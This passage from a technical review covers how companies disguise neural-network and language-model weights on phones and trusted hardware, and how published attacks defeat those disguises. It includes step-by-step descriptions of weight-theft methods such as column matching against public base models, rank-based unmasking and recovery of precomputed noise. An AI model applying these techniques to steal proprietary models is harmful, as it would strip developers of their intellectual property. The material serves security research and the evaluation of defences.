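DLModelExplorer runs the model on made-up inputs and records each layer's weights when the library loads them. To detect dummy layers, it makes each layer in turn return its input unchanged and checks whether the model's results change. It then identifies each real layer's operation from the sizes of its arrays, or by trying known operations until one gives the same output.

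On the same ten models, the tool recovered 98.76 per cent of the weights to within 0.0001 and distinguished real layers from dummies with 99.89 per cent accuracy. It took 5 to 20 minutes per model.

The group's new defence, DynaMO, aims to keep the true weights from appearing even while the model runs. It multiplies one layer's weights by a secret number and builds the correction into the weights of a later layer. If the next layer instead began by dividing by the secret number, an attacker would notice the extra division and read the number from it.

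For example, the one-neuron network used earlier computes 2·ReLU(3*x* − 6) + 1. Halving the numbers inside the ReLU and doubling the weight outside gives 4·ReLU(1.5*x* − 3) + 1. Both versions return 13 when *x* is 4, and the second contains no separate correction step.

Many mobile networks use a version of ReLU that also limits its output to 6, so that 8 becomes 6. If DynaMO halves the 8 first, the resulting 4 is below the limit, and doubling it later to correct for the halving gives 8 instead of 6. DynaMO therefore applies the limit again after the correction. It can also make a dummy layer do the correction, so that removing the dummy layer changes the model's output.

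DLModelExplorer recovered 52.52 per cent of the weights from models obfuscated with DynaMO and recognised only 0.5 per cent of the dummy layers. These figures overstate the protection against theft, because a rescaled weight counts as a failed extraction. The disguised network gives the same outputs as the original, apart from tiny rounding errors, so an attacker who copies all of it, including the dummy layers, has a working model.

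An attacker could also use a public base model to help find the original scale. If two weights in a layer of the base model are 1 and −3, and the corresponding weights in the app are 0.51 and −1.49, the company probably halved that layer's weights.

### Replacing the file with a program

An app protected with ModelObfuscator still contains a model file in a recognisable format, so an attacker can find it by searching the app for typical file names and keywords. *Model-less Is the Best Model* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2024) presents CustomDLCoder, a tool that replaces the file with a C++ program that contains the weights and performs only that model's calculations.

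The tool looks up each layer's code in the open-source TFLite library and keeps only the part needed for the chosen device and number format. It then adds the layer's settings and weights. Some settings normally depend on the state of the device, so the tool tries likely combinations until the program gives the same results as the original model on 100 random inputs.

The tests covered eleven models, including the language model GPT-2. The keyword search found all eleven when ModelObfuscator protected them, but none after CustomDLCoder had converted them. That conversion also left no file for the format converters to work on.

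The table shows the average overhead of the three defences relative to an unprotected TFLite model. The time and memory figures for ModelObfuscator were measured on a workstation.

| | ModelObfuscator | DynaMO | CustomDLCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Running time | About 1% longer | 4% longer on a workstation, 1% on a phone | 22% shorter on a workstation, 24% on a phone |
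| Working memory | 20% more | 28% more | 69% less on a workstation, 36% less on a phone |
| Size of model and library | 3.2 to 59.8 MB larger | – | 52 MB instead of 94 MB |

CustomDLCoder saves time and memory because its programs skip the general-purpose steps of reading and preparing a model file. ModelObfuscator makes the app larger because its library needs separate code for every renamed layer. In the largest case, the model file shrank by 66 megabytes, but the library grew by 126 megabytes. At the same ratio, the 600-megabyte tutoring model would grow to about 1.1 gigabytes.

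A generated program still has to contain the weights. The GPT-2 program takes up 309 megabytes, most of it weights. Zhou and colleagues suggest obfuscating the program with ordinary tools, but they did not test this or try an attack designed for their own programs.

### Decompiling a compiled network

Companies also compile networks to make them faster. Compilers such as TVM and Glow translate each layer, or a few neighbouring layers together, into a machine-code function for particular array sizes. The compiled code looks very different from a model file and varies with the compiler and its settings.

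Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables*, showed that the original network can still be recovered. Their decompiler, BTD, works in three stages:

1. A small neural network, trained on functions from other compiled models, identifies the type of layer that each function computes.
2. BTD runs the program on any valid input, even a meaningless image, and follows the data from one function to the next. This shows how the layers are connected.
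3. Symbolic execution expresses a layer's output as a formula made up of values at particular memory addresses. The pattern of addresses gives the array sizes and shows where the weights are, so BTD can read them from memory.

If the formula for one output number adds up 27 products, and the image values in them come from a 3 × 3 patch in each of three colour channels, the layer must be a convolution with 3 × 3 filters. The method works across compilers because a compiler can reorder the additions or carry out several at once, but it cannot change which numbers the layer multiplies.

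Liu and colleagues tested their decompiler, BTD, on programs produced by eight versions of three compilers, TVM, Glow and Microsoft's NNFusion. BTD identified the layer types with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy for TVM and 100 per cent for Glow. It correctly recovered 59 of the 65 compiled programs, and an experienced user could quickly repair three more. In the largest network, with 138 million parameters, fewer than 0.1 per cent of the parameters were wrong with TVM and none with Glow. BTD took 60 hours to process all 65 programs.

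BTD handles programs for x86 processors, while most phones use Arm. Its tests also did not include transformers, the type of network that the tutoring app uses. Later tools have extended the approach. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that REDLC recovered 18 TVM-compiled models with 99 per cent accuracy. *NeuroDeX* (2025) describes a decompiler that also covers quantised models. It relies partly on the checks that TVM's functions make on the size and type of their inputs before they start. For example, the code of a function that accepts only 28 × 28 arrays contains the number 28 twice.

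Liu and colleagues expect that code obfuscation would make the layers harder to identify, and that rearranging the weights in memory would disrupt the patterns that BTD relies on. They left programs protected in these ways to future work, so their results apply only to ordinary compilation.

### Why the structure is hard to conceal

A neural network spends most of its time multiplying large arrays of numbers, and this stands out from the rest of an app's activity. If a function takes 1,000 numbers and multiplies them by three million weights, using each weight once, it probably computes a layer with 3,000 outputs. A language model runs nearly identical blocks of layers for each piece of text, so an attacker can see the same pattern many times.

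Code obfuscation can disguise the instructions around these multiplications, but applying a method such as virtualisation to the multiplications themselves would make the model too slow.

Some attackers can infer a model's structure without reading the program. Huang and colleagues describe one attack that recognises a network's architecture from the phone's power consumption, and another, DeepCache, that uses traces of the network's activity in the processor's cache. None of the three defences above was tested against such attacks. CustomDLCoder's programs have the same pattern of processor use as the original models, and Zhou and colleagues warn that DynaMO may not be effective against these attacks for a similar reason.

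Side-channel and advanced memory techniques are less reliable outside the laboratory. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a large study in which these techniques often failed on real apps. The phone's owner seldom needs them, however, because inspecting the program directly is easier.

The attacker may also know the structure already. ModelObfuscator's test set included a fruit recogniser and a skin-cancer classifier from real Android apps. Their structures scored 0.98 and 0.99 for similarity to MobileNet, a public network. Likewise, a rival who suspects that the tutoring app uses Qwen can download Qwen and look up the number, order and size of its layers. A few measurements from the app would confirm the guess. Hiding the structure would then protect very little, because the company's secret is in the weights.

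### Testing against an attacker who knows the scheme

ModelObfuscator resisted every attack in its first evaluation, but the first tool written specifically to attack it recovered almost all the weights from the same models. The first evaluation had mostly tested whether existing software could process an unfamiliar format, so it gave little indication of how well ModelObfuscator would protect a model from a competitor prepared to write new software.

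DynaMO has not yet been tested in an equivalent way. Its evaluation used the older tools and DLModelExplorer, which the researchers had built to attack the previous generation of defences. An attacker who knew how DynaMO worked would look for rescaled layers or simply keep them. All three defences are open source, so attackers can obfuscate their own models and compare the results with the originals.

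DLModelExplorer finds the weights by looking for recognisable function names in the TFLite library, and a company could remove or disguise those names. Zhou and colleagues recommended obfuscating the library's code when they introduced ModelObfuscator, but neither paper measures how much longer an attack would then take. The attack time of 5 to 20 minutes is therefore a fair estimate for the tool as published, but could be too low for a carefully built commercial app.

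A more informative evaluation would give attackers the obfuscator, its documentation and time to write their own tools, and would judge success by whether the stolen copy works. Attackers in the WhibOx contests had similar time and freedom, although the designs were secret, and broke almost every entry before the deadline. There is no comparable public record for obfuscated models.

The two 2026 reviews of on-device AI differ on how much these defences achieve. Tsiatsikas and colleagues call obfuscation effective against reverse engineering and model theft, and summarise the three tools largely as their developers do. Elsewhere in the review, however, they conclude that encryption and code obfuscation are insufficient, based on DeMistify, the tool that reuses models through an app's own code.

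Huang and colleagues are more sceptical. They report that DLModelExplorer succeeded against ModelObfuscator, and they consider obfuscation limited because the obfuscated model must still produce the original answers on the attacker's device. The evidence favours their view, at least for attackers who write their own tools. CustomDLCoder seems to work well against someone who only searches apps for standard model files, and it also makes the app smaller and usually faster.

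## Disguising weights with help from a small trusted component

The defences described so far give the attacker the whole program in disguised form. A small piece of trusted hardware can keep part of the program inaccessible to the attacker, which in theory allows much stronger protection. However, a neural network has a very large number of weights, and the trusted hardware has to stay small.

### Why a chip escapes the impossibility theorem

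In Barak and colleagues' impossibility proof, the attacker runs one program, *D*, on the complete code of another, *C*. If *C*'s code works only with a chip that holds a secret key, this attack fails because *D* cannot call the chip when it runs that code. The attacker can still run *C* with the chip, but this gives only black-box access.

In 2010, Goyal and others proved that a very simple chip that encrypts, decrypts and computes one type of logic gate is enough for virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscation of every efficient program. Their construction was too slow to use, so in *HOP* (2017), Nayak, Fletcher and colleagues designed a faster one around a full processor that contains a secret key. The company encrypts its program for this processor, which decrypts it, runs it on the customer's input for a fixed time and returns only the output.

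A large program also needs memory outside the processor. Even if the data there is encrypted, the order in which the program uses memory addresses can reveal what it is doing. HOP therefore uses oblivious RAM, a technique that keeps moving the data around so that the addresses reveal nothing. On a prototype, programs took 8 to 76 times as long as on an unprotected system. The security proof does not cover attackers who measure the processor's power consumption or induce faults in it.

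*OBSCURE* (Mercadier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) returns to a much smaller chip, which needs less than 1.3 kilobytes of working memory, not counting what its encryption routines use. The phone's main processor runs the program but handles only encrypted values. It sends them to the chip with a short batch of encrypted instructions, and the chip decrypts everything, does the calculation and encrypts the results. The encryption also ties each value to one run and one place in the program, so an attacker cannot mix values from different runs.

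If the chip resists tampering, OBSCURE achieves VBB. It also has a faster mode that hides a program's constants but not its structure, which suits a network whose architecture is public. Even in this mode, Mercadier and colleagues estimate that encrypting one AES block would take 0.4 to 0.5 seconds on a small 120-megahertz chip, at least 30,000 times as long as with ordinary code. A network that recognises handwritten digits using about 100,000 weights would need 36.7 seconds per image. At the same rate per weight, the tutoring model would take two and a half days to produce one token.

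### Sharing the work with a fast processor

Partitioned execution gives up the proof in exchange for speed. It uses the trusted execution environment (TEE) that a device may already have and leaves the large multiplications to an untrusted graphics processor. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that multiplying by the weights accounts for about 66 per cent of a language model's calculations, and the multiplications inside the attention step for another 25 per cent.

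Researchers in this area write a layer's input as a row *x* and put it to the left of the weights, so the layer computes *xW* and each neuron's incoming weights form a column of *W*. A layer then takes three steps:

1. The TEE gives the graphics processor a disguised version of *W*.
2. The graphics processor multiplies *x* by the disguised matrix and returns the result.
3. The TEE corrects the result to get *xW*, applies the nonlinear function and prepares the input for the next layer.

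Wang and colleagues measured how much time this can save on a computer with SGX, Intel's TEE. GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, took 23.3 seconds per input when it ran entirely inside the TEE. It took 4.3 seconds when a graphics processor did the large multiplications with undisguised weights.

The most secure disguise would add a random number to every weight. The TEE would release *W* + *R*, where *R* is a random matrix the same size as *W*, and the graphics processor would return *xW* + *xR*. If the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number and the TEE never reuses *R*, the disguised matrix reveals nothing about the weights. But the TEE then has to calculate *xR* to subtract it, which takes as many multiplications as calculating *xW*, so using the graphics processor saves the TEE no work.

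### Four cheap disguises

A useful disguise must therefore be much easier to remove than a full random mask. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, a paper from Tsinghua University published in September, show that several prominent schemes use only four kinds:

- Column permutation changes the order of the columns.
- Column scaling multiplies each column by its own secret number.
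- A sparse mask adds random numbers to a small share of the weights.
- A low-rank mask changes every weight, but builds all the changes from a few secret columns. With rank 2, for example, it adds a mixture of the same two secret columns to each column of *W*.

The table shows what it costs to undo each of them for one input to a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs.

| Disguise | Matrix the attacker sees | Correction in the TEE | Multiplications or divisions |
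|---|---|---|---|
| Full random mask | *W* + *R* | Subtract *xR* | 589,824 |
| Column permutation | *W*Π | Put the results back in order | 0 |
| Column scaling | *WD* | Divide each result by its secret number | 768 |
| Sparse mask on 1% of weights | *W* + *S* | Subtract *xS* | About 5,900 |
| Low-rank mask of rank 2 | *W* + *AB*<sup>T</sup> | Subtract (*xA*)*B*<sup>T</sup> | 3,072 |

The low-rank mask takes little computation because *xA* is calculated first. *A* has only two columns, so *xA* is two numbers, and multiplying these by *B*<sup>T</sup> gives all 768 corrections.

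Zhou and colleagues prove that every efficient combination of these disguises has the form

(*W* + *S* + *L*)*D*Π

where *S* is a sparse mask, *L* is a low-rank mask, *D* holds the scaling factors and Π reorders the columns. Two reorderings in a row have the same effect as one, and so do two scalings. Scaling or reordering a sparse mask gives another sparse mask, and the same is true of a low-rank mask. A designer who applies twenty of these disguises in some elaborate order therefore gets a matrix of the same form as one who applies each of them once, although the masks may be somewhat denser or have a higher rank.

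Most published schemes are simple cases of this form. NNSplitter and Magnitude use only a sparse mask, which in NNSplitter changes about 0.002 per cent of the weights. LoRO uses only a low-rank mask, TransLinkGuard only permutation, and SOTER and TSQP only scaling. ArrowCloak combines a low-rank mask with scaling and permutation. GroupCover does not fit the form because it mixes whole groups of columns together, which hides more but makes the TEE do considerably more work.

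### Recognising the columns of a public model

Permutation and scaling resemble the network symmetries described earlier. They make a matrix look very different from the original but offer little protection when the attacker has the public base model. Suppose one layer of the base model has the columns (3, 4) and (4, −3), and fine-tuning changes them to (3.1, 4) and (4.2, −3). The TEE halves the first column, doubles the second and swaps them, so the graphics processor receives (8.4, −6) and (1.55, 2).

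For the input (1, 2), the graphics processor returns −3.6 and 5.55. The TEE divides the first by 2 and the second by 0.5, then swaps them to get 11.1 and −1.8, which are the correct results for the fine-tuned layer.

An attacker can find out which column is which by comparing directions. The cosine similarity of two columns *u* and *v* is

(*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

where *u* · *v* is the sum of the products of their matching entries and |*u*| is the length of *u*. It is 1 if the columns point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Multiplying a column by a positive number does not affect it.

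| Column the attacker sees | Similarity to (3, 4) | Similarity to (4, −3) |
|---|---|---|
| (8.4, −6) | 0.02 | 0.9997 |
| (1.55, 2) | 0.9999 | 0.02 |

The attacker swaps the columns back and rescales each to length 5, the length of the matching column in the base model. The resulting weights, (3.06, 3.95) and (4.07, −2.91), are within about 3 per cent of the secret ones. Because only the lengths are wrong, a little training can correct them.

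Wang and colleagues turned this idea into an attack called ArrowMatch. In real models, the columns have hundreds of entries and are even easier to tell apart. The researchers measured cosine distance (1 minus the similarity). A fine-tuned column was on average 0.0006 away from the base model column it came from, while the next closest base model column was 0.80 away.

The researchers tested ArrowMatch on five schemes, including SOTER, TSQP and TransLinkGuard, using versions of BERT, GPT-2 and the image model ViT. After matching the columns, the attacker trained the recovered model on labelled examples amounting to less than 1 per cent of the original training data. The attack's score was the accuracy of this surrogate model divided by the accuracy of a surrogate made with only black-box access. ArrowMatch scored 1.67 on average, and an attacker with the unprotected weights scored 1.70.

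For example, when TransLinkGuard protected the original model, the surrogate classified images into 100 categories with about 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 93 per cent using the unprotected weights and 44 per cent using only black-box access.

TSQP trains the model to be less similar to its base, which should make matching harder. But making it too different reduces its accuracy, and ArrowMatch still scored 1.64 against TSQP. ArrowMatch also worked on models fine-tuned with LoRA, a common method that trains small additional matrices instead of all the weights.

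These schemes looked secure because earlier evaluations often tested an attacker who simply continued training the disguised weights. That attacker scores only about 0.64, worse than one who ignores the disguised weights, because scrambled columns are a very poor starting point for training.

### Changing the directions

Wang and colleagues also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak. It scales each column, adds a different multiple of one secret column *v* to each, and then reorders them, so the columns' directions no longer match those of the base model. The TEE can undo the change with little computation because it only has to calculate one number, *xv*, for each input and subtract the right multiple of it from each result.

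ArrowMatch scored only 1.10 against ArrowCloak. GPT2-XL took 6.4 seconds per input with ArrowCloak and 4.3 seconds with partitioned execution and no disguise.

Wang and colleagues also argued that ArrowCloak's security depends on the hardness of learning with errors (LWE), one of the assumptions behind iO. They wrote the base model's weights as the disguised weights multiplied by a secret matrix, plus small errors from fine-tuning. This has the form of an LWE problem, but it only suggests that someone who could solve LWE could break ArrowCloak. A security proof would have to show the reverse, that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could solve LWE. ArrowCloak's secret matrix is also far from random. It consists of scaling, reordering and multiples of one column, and an attacker can exploit that structure.

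Xiong, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LoRO*, similarly chose a low-rank mask because it changes every weight. They reported a model-stealing score of 0.94 and an average running time of 1.49 times the baseline, compared with 112 times for running everything in the TEE.

However, a low-rank mask hides much less than it appears to. Suppose a mask of rank 1 adds multiples of (1, 1, 0) to every column, and turns (5, 2, 7) into (15, 12, 7). An attacker who knows the direction (1, 1, 0), but not the multiple, can still tell that the first entry minus the second is 3 and that the third entry is 7. The mask therefore hides only one of the three numbers that describe the column. In a layer with 768 inputs, a mask of rank 2 hides only two of the 768 numbers that describe each column.

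### Comparing several disguises of the same weights

The attacker does not know the direction of the mask at first. Collapse, Zhou and colleagues' attack on the canonical form, finds it by comparing different disguises of the same matrix. The attacker has these disguises because many schemes regularly change their secret keys, which was meant to make attacks harder. Zhou and colleagues assume that the sparse mask stays the same while the low-rank mask, the scaling and the column order change.

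The attack has three stages.

The first stage matches the columns of one version with those of another. The attacker takes 80 columns from each and calculates the rank of all 160 together, which is the number of columns that remain after removing any that are combinations of the others. If both sets come from the same 80 original columns and the masks have rank 2, the rank is 80 + 2 + 2 = 84. Each column in the first set without a match in the second adds one. In a layer with 768 columns, two random sets usually have about eight originals in common, which gives a rank of 156. The attacker exchanges columns one at a time, keeps the exchanges that lower the rank, and stops at 84. The attacker then removes and adds single columns to find exactly which ones match.

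The second stage removes the low-rank masks. The attacker takes two separate groups of columns from the same two versions. The groups contain different weights but the same masks, so any directions they share must come from the masks. The attacker removes these directions from the columns, which also removes a small part of the weights. A second pair of versions has different masks and still contains the missing part, so the attacker can recover it by solving a system of linear equations.

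The columns still have the wrong lengths and order, and the sparse mask remains. In the third stage, the attacker matches the columns with the base model's, as in ArrowMatch, and estimates their lengths. A few individual weights will differ unusually strongly from the base model's, probably because of the sparse mask. The attacker replaces them with the base model's values and corrects the remaining errors with a little training.

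In experiments on BERT, ViT and two Qwen2.5 models, Collapse scored 1.45 times the black-box baseline on average, compared with 1.46 times for an attacker with full access to the weights. Collapse scored about the same against ArrowCloak and LoRO, and 1.44 times the baseline against all four disguises together.

One of the models was Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is slightly smaller than the tutoring model and from the same family. When judging whether a text was positive or negative, the attacker's copy was right 92 per cent of the time despite all four disguises, compared with 94 per cent for full access and 51 per cent for black-box access. The accuracy figures come from single runs. All the tasks were classification, so the figures do not directly measure how well a stolen model would write vocabulary cards. But when Zhou and colleagues checked each stage of the attack on BERT, it recovered the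 hidden parts almost perfectly, so I do not expect the ability to write to be much harder to steal.

Zhou and colleagues point out that changing the keys more often can make a scheme weaker, because each change gives the attacker another version to compare. If the sparse mask changes too, they describe an adapted attack that repeats the rank calculation on small random selections of rows. Selections that contain a masked weight usually have a higher rank, so the repeated calculations gradually reveal where the masked weights are.

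### Noise from a short list

Disguising the weights does not protect them if an attacker can read the values that pass between layers. If a layer takes 768 values as input, an attacker with 768 linearly independent input vectors and their correct outputs can calculate every weight by solving linear equations. Similarly, the TEE in TransLinkGuard must reorder the values to match the reordered weights, so someone who saw the values before and after would learn the secret order. Many designs therefore add random noise *m* to the values before they leave the TEE and subtract its effect, *mW*, from the result.

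This has the same problem as the full random mask, because calculating *mW* for new noise takes as long as the original multiplication. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, measured the delay for LLaMA-3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The first token took 187 seconds with new noise each time and 3.6 seconds with a common shortcut. In the shortcut, the TEE calculates *mW* in advance for a short list of noise vectors. For each input, it then mixes the vectors in random proportions and mixes their *mW* results in the same proportions.

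The shortcut makes the noise predictable. Suppose the list contains a single vector, which becomes (1, 2, 3) after the secret reordering. The attacker, who controls everything outside the TEE, submits (0, 0, 0) and sees (2, 4, 6). This output is only noise, so they know the noise is always a multiple of (1, 2, 3). They then submit (1, 0, 0) and see (5, 10, 16). Subtracting 1 from the third entry gives (5, 10, 15), a multiple of (1, 2, 3), but subtracting it from the first or second entry does not. The TEE must therefore have moved the first entry to third place.

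The real attack works the same way with more numbers. Saini and colleagues used a list of ten noise vectors, each with 14,336 entries, so the noise was always a mixture of ten directions. A few more than ten queries with zeros reveal all ten directions. The attacker then calculates a filter that removes these directions from any output, and submits one query per entry to see where that entry goes.

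The attack needed 14,346 queries and about six minutes to recover the secret order for one layer of LLaMA-3 8B. For a layer of the largest LLaMA model, with 405 billion parameters, it took about 101 minutes. The attacker can repeat this for each layer. A copy reconstructed this way scored the same as the original on a mathematics benchmark and produced 240 tokens per second instead of 18 because it no longer needed the TEE.

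Unlike ArrowMatch and Collapse, this attack does not require a public base model, so a model trained from scratch would be just as vulnerable. A longer list of noise vectors adds little protection, because the attack time grows only in proportion to the list's length. Memory also limits the list, since a TEE with 128 megabytes has room for at most about 56 vectors per layer of LLaMA-3 8B.

Saini and colleagues ran the attack on a simulation of a protocol like TransLinkGuard's, not on a commercial product. The result applies to any design that takes this shortcut and accepts inputs from the attacker. A design that generated new noise for every input would resist the attack but be about 52 times slower to produce its first token.

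The same weakness affects SOTER and TSQP, which check that the graphics processor returns correct results. Their TEEs mix test inputs with known answers into the real inputs, and build the test inputs from ten fixed vectors. An attacker who works out the directions of these vectors can recognise the tests, answer them correctly and falsify all the other results. This doesn't reveal the weights, but it could matter for a model that filters harmful content or detects fraud.

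### Newer disguises

*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) proposes ConvShatter, a disguise for image networks. ConvShatter subtracts a secret mixture of random filters from each of a layer's real filters, gives the graphics processor both the altered filters and the random ones, and adds decoys. It also shuffles the filters and their channels. The TEE holds the proportions of the mixture and uses them to combine the results correctly. The paper reports that the best existing attacks did no better than random guessing.

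ConvShatter has a weakness that those attacks may not have used. To save time, it subtracts the same mixture from every filter in a layer, which leaves the differences between filters unchanged. If two filters have the weights 5 and 3 in the same position and the mixture has 10, the disguised weights are −5 and −7, which still differ by 2. An attacker could therefore compare these differences with those in the public base model, after allowing for the changed order. In terms of the canonical form, the disguise is mainly a low-rank mask of rank 1 combined with reordering. ConvShatter also calculates the effect of its noise in advance, so it may be open to an attack like that of Saini and colleagues.

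Zhou and colleagues propose two further disguises that are meant to defeat Collapse. The first replaces each column with a mixture of two columns. The second also mixes the rows of the matrix in pairs, and mixes the entries of the input in a matching way so that the result stays correct. Together with the masks, they give

*M*<sub>*X*</sub><sup>−1</sup>(*W* + *L* + *S*)*M*<sub>*W*</sub>

where *M*<sub>*W*</sub> mixes the columns and *M*<sub>*X*</sub> mixes the input. Both matrices consist mostly of zeros, and so do their inverses, so the TEE can apply and undo them quickly.

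Mixing only the columns would probably not be enough. Different columns of a large model are almost at right angles to each other, so a mixture of two would resemble exactly two columns of the base model. An attacker could look for the best two matches instead of one. Mixing the rows as well prevents this, because it scrambles the entries within each column.

Collapse scored 1.00 on average against the new combination, no better than black-box access, with individual scores from 0.78 to 1.31. This is weak evidence that the new disguises will last, because Zhou and colleagues did not adapt the attack, which they had built for the older disguises. They also claim no formal security. ArrowCloak's score of 1.10 likewise came from an attack designed for earlier schemes, and it rose to about 1.45 under a later attack designed to cover ArrowCloak too.

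Running a model with the new disguises takes about as long as with the old ones. One block of BERT took 903 milliseconds in a prototype, compared with 923 for ArrowCloak. Only 5 of the 903 milliseconds went on the graphics processor's calculations, and the rest went on preparing the data, transferring it and correcting the results. A better implementation could reduce this overhead, but a faster graphics processor would hardly help.

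In *SLIM*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe the same dilemma before proposing their own scheme. They say that existing schemes with security guarantees are slow because they call the TEE so often, and that the fast ones are insecure.

### Attacks on the trusted hardware

All of these schemes assume that the attacker cannot see inside the TEE, but researchers have found ways to extract models despite such hardware or from the connections around it. Zhou and colleagues list HyperTheft (2024), which recovers weights from TEE-protected networks by observing encrypted data, and the Hermes attack (2021), which reconstructs models from the traffic between a computer's main processor and its graphics card. DeepSteal (2022) extracts weights from memory using RowHammer, a technique that exploits electrical interference between neighbouring memory cells. Mercadier and colleagues attribute the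 many attacks on TEEs partly to the TEEs' complexity and the resources they share with the main processor, and expect a small separate chip to be easier to defend. Accelerators with built-in confidential computing, such as Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell, extend the protected area to the graphics processor, so the company would not need to disguise the weights. But they require hardware and firmware that many consumer devices lack, and the company still has to trust that the hardware does not leak.

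*TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also avoids disguises, by keeping the whole language model inside a phone's TEE. Attacks on disguised matrices don't apply because the weights never leave the TEE in a form the attacker can read. The hardware's isolation becomes even more important, since anyone who breaks it gets the original, undisguised weights.
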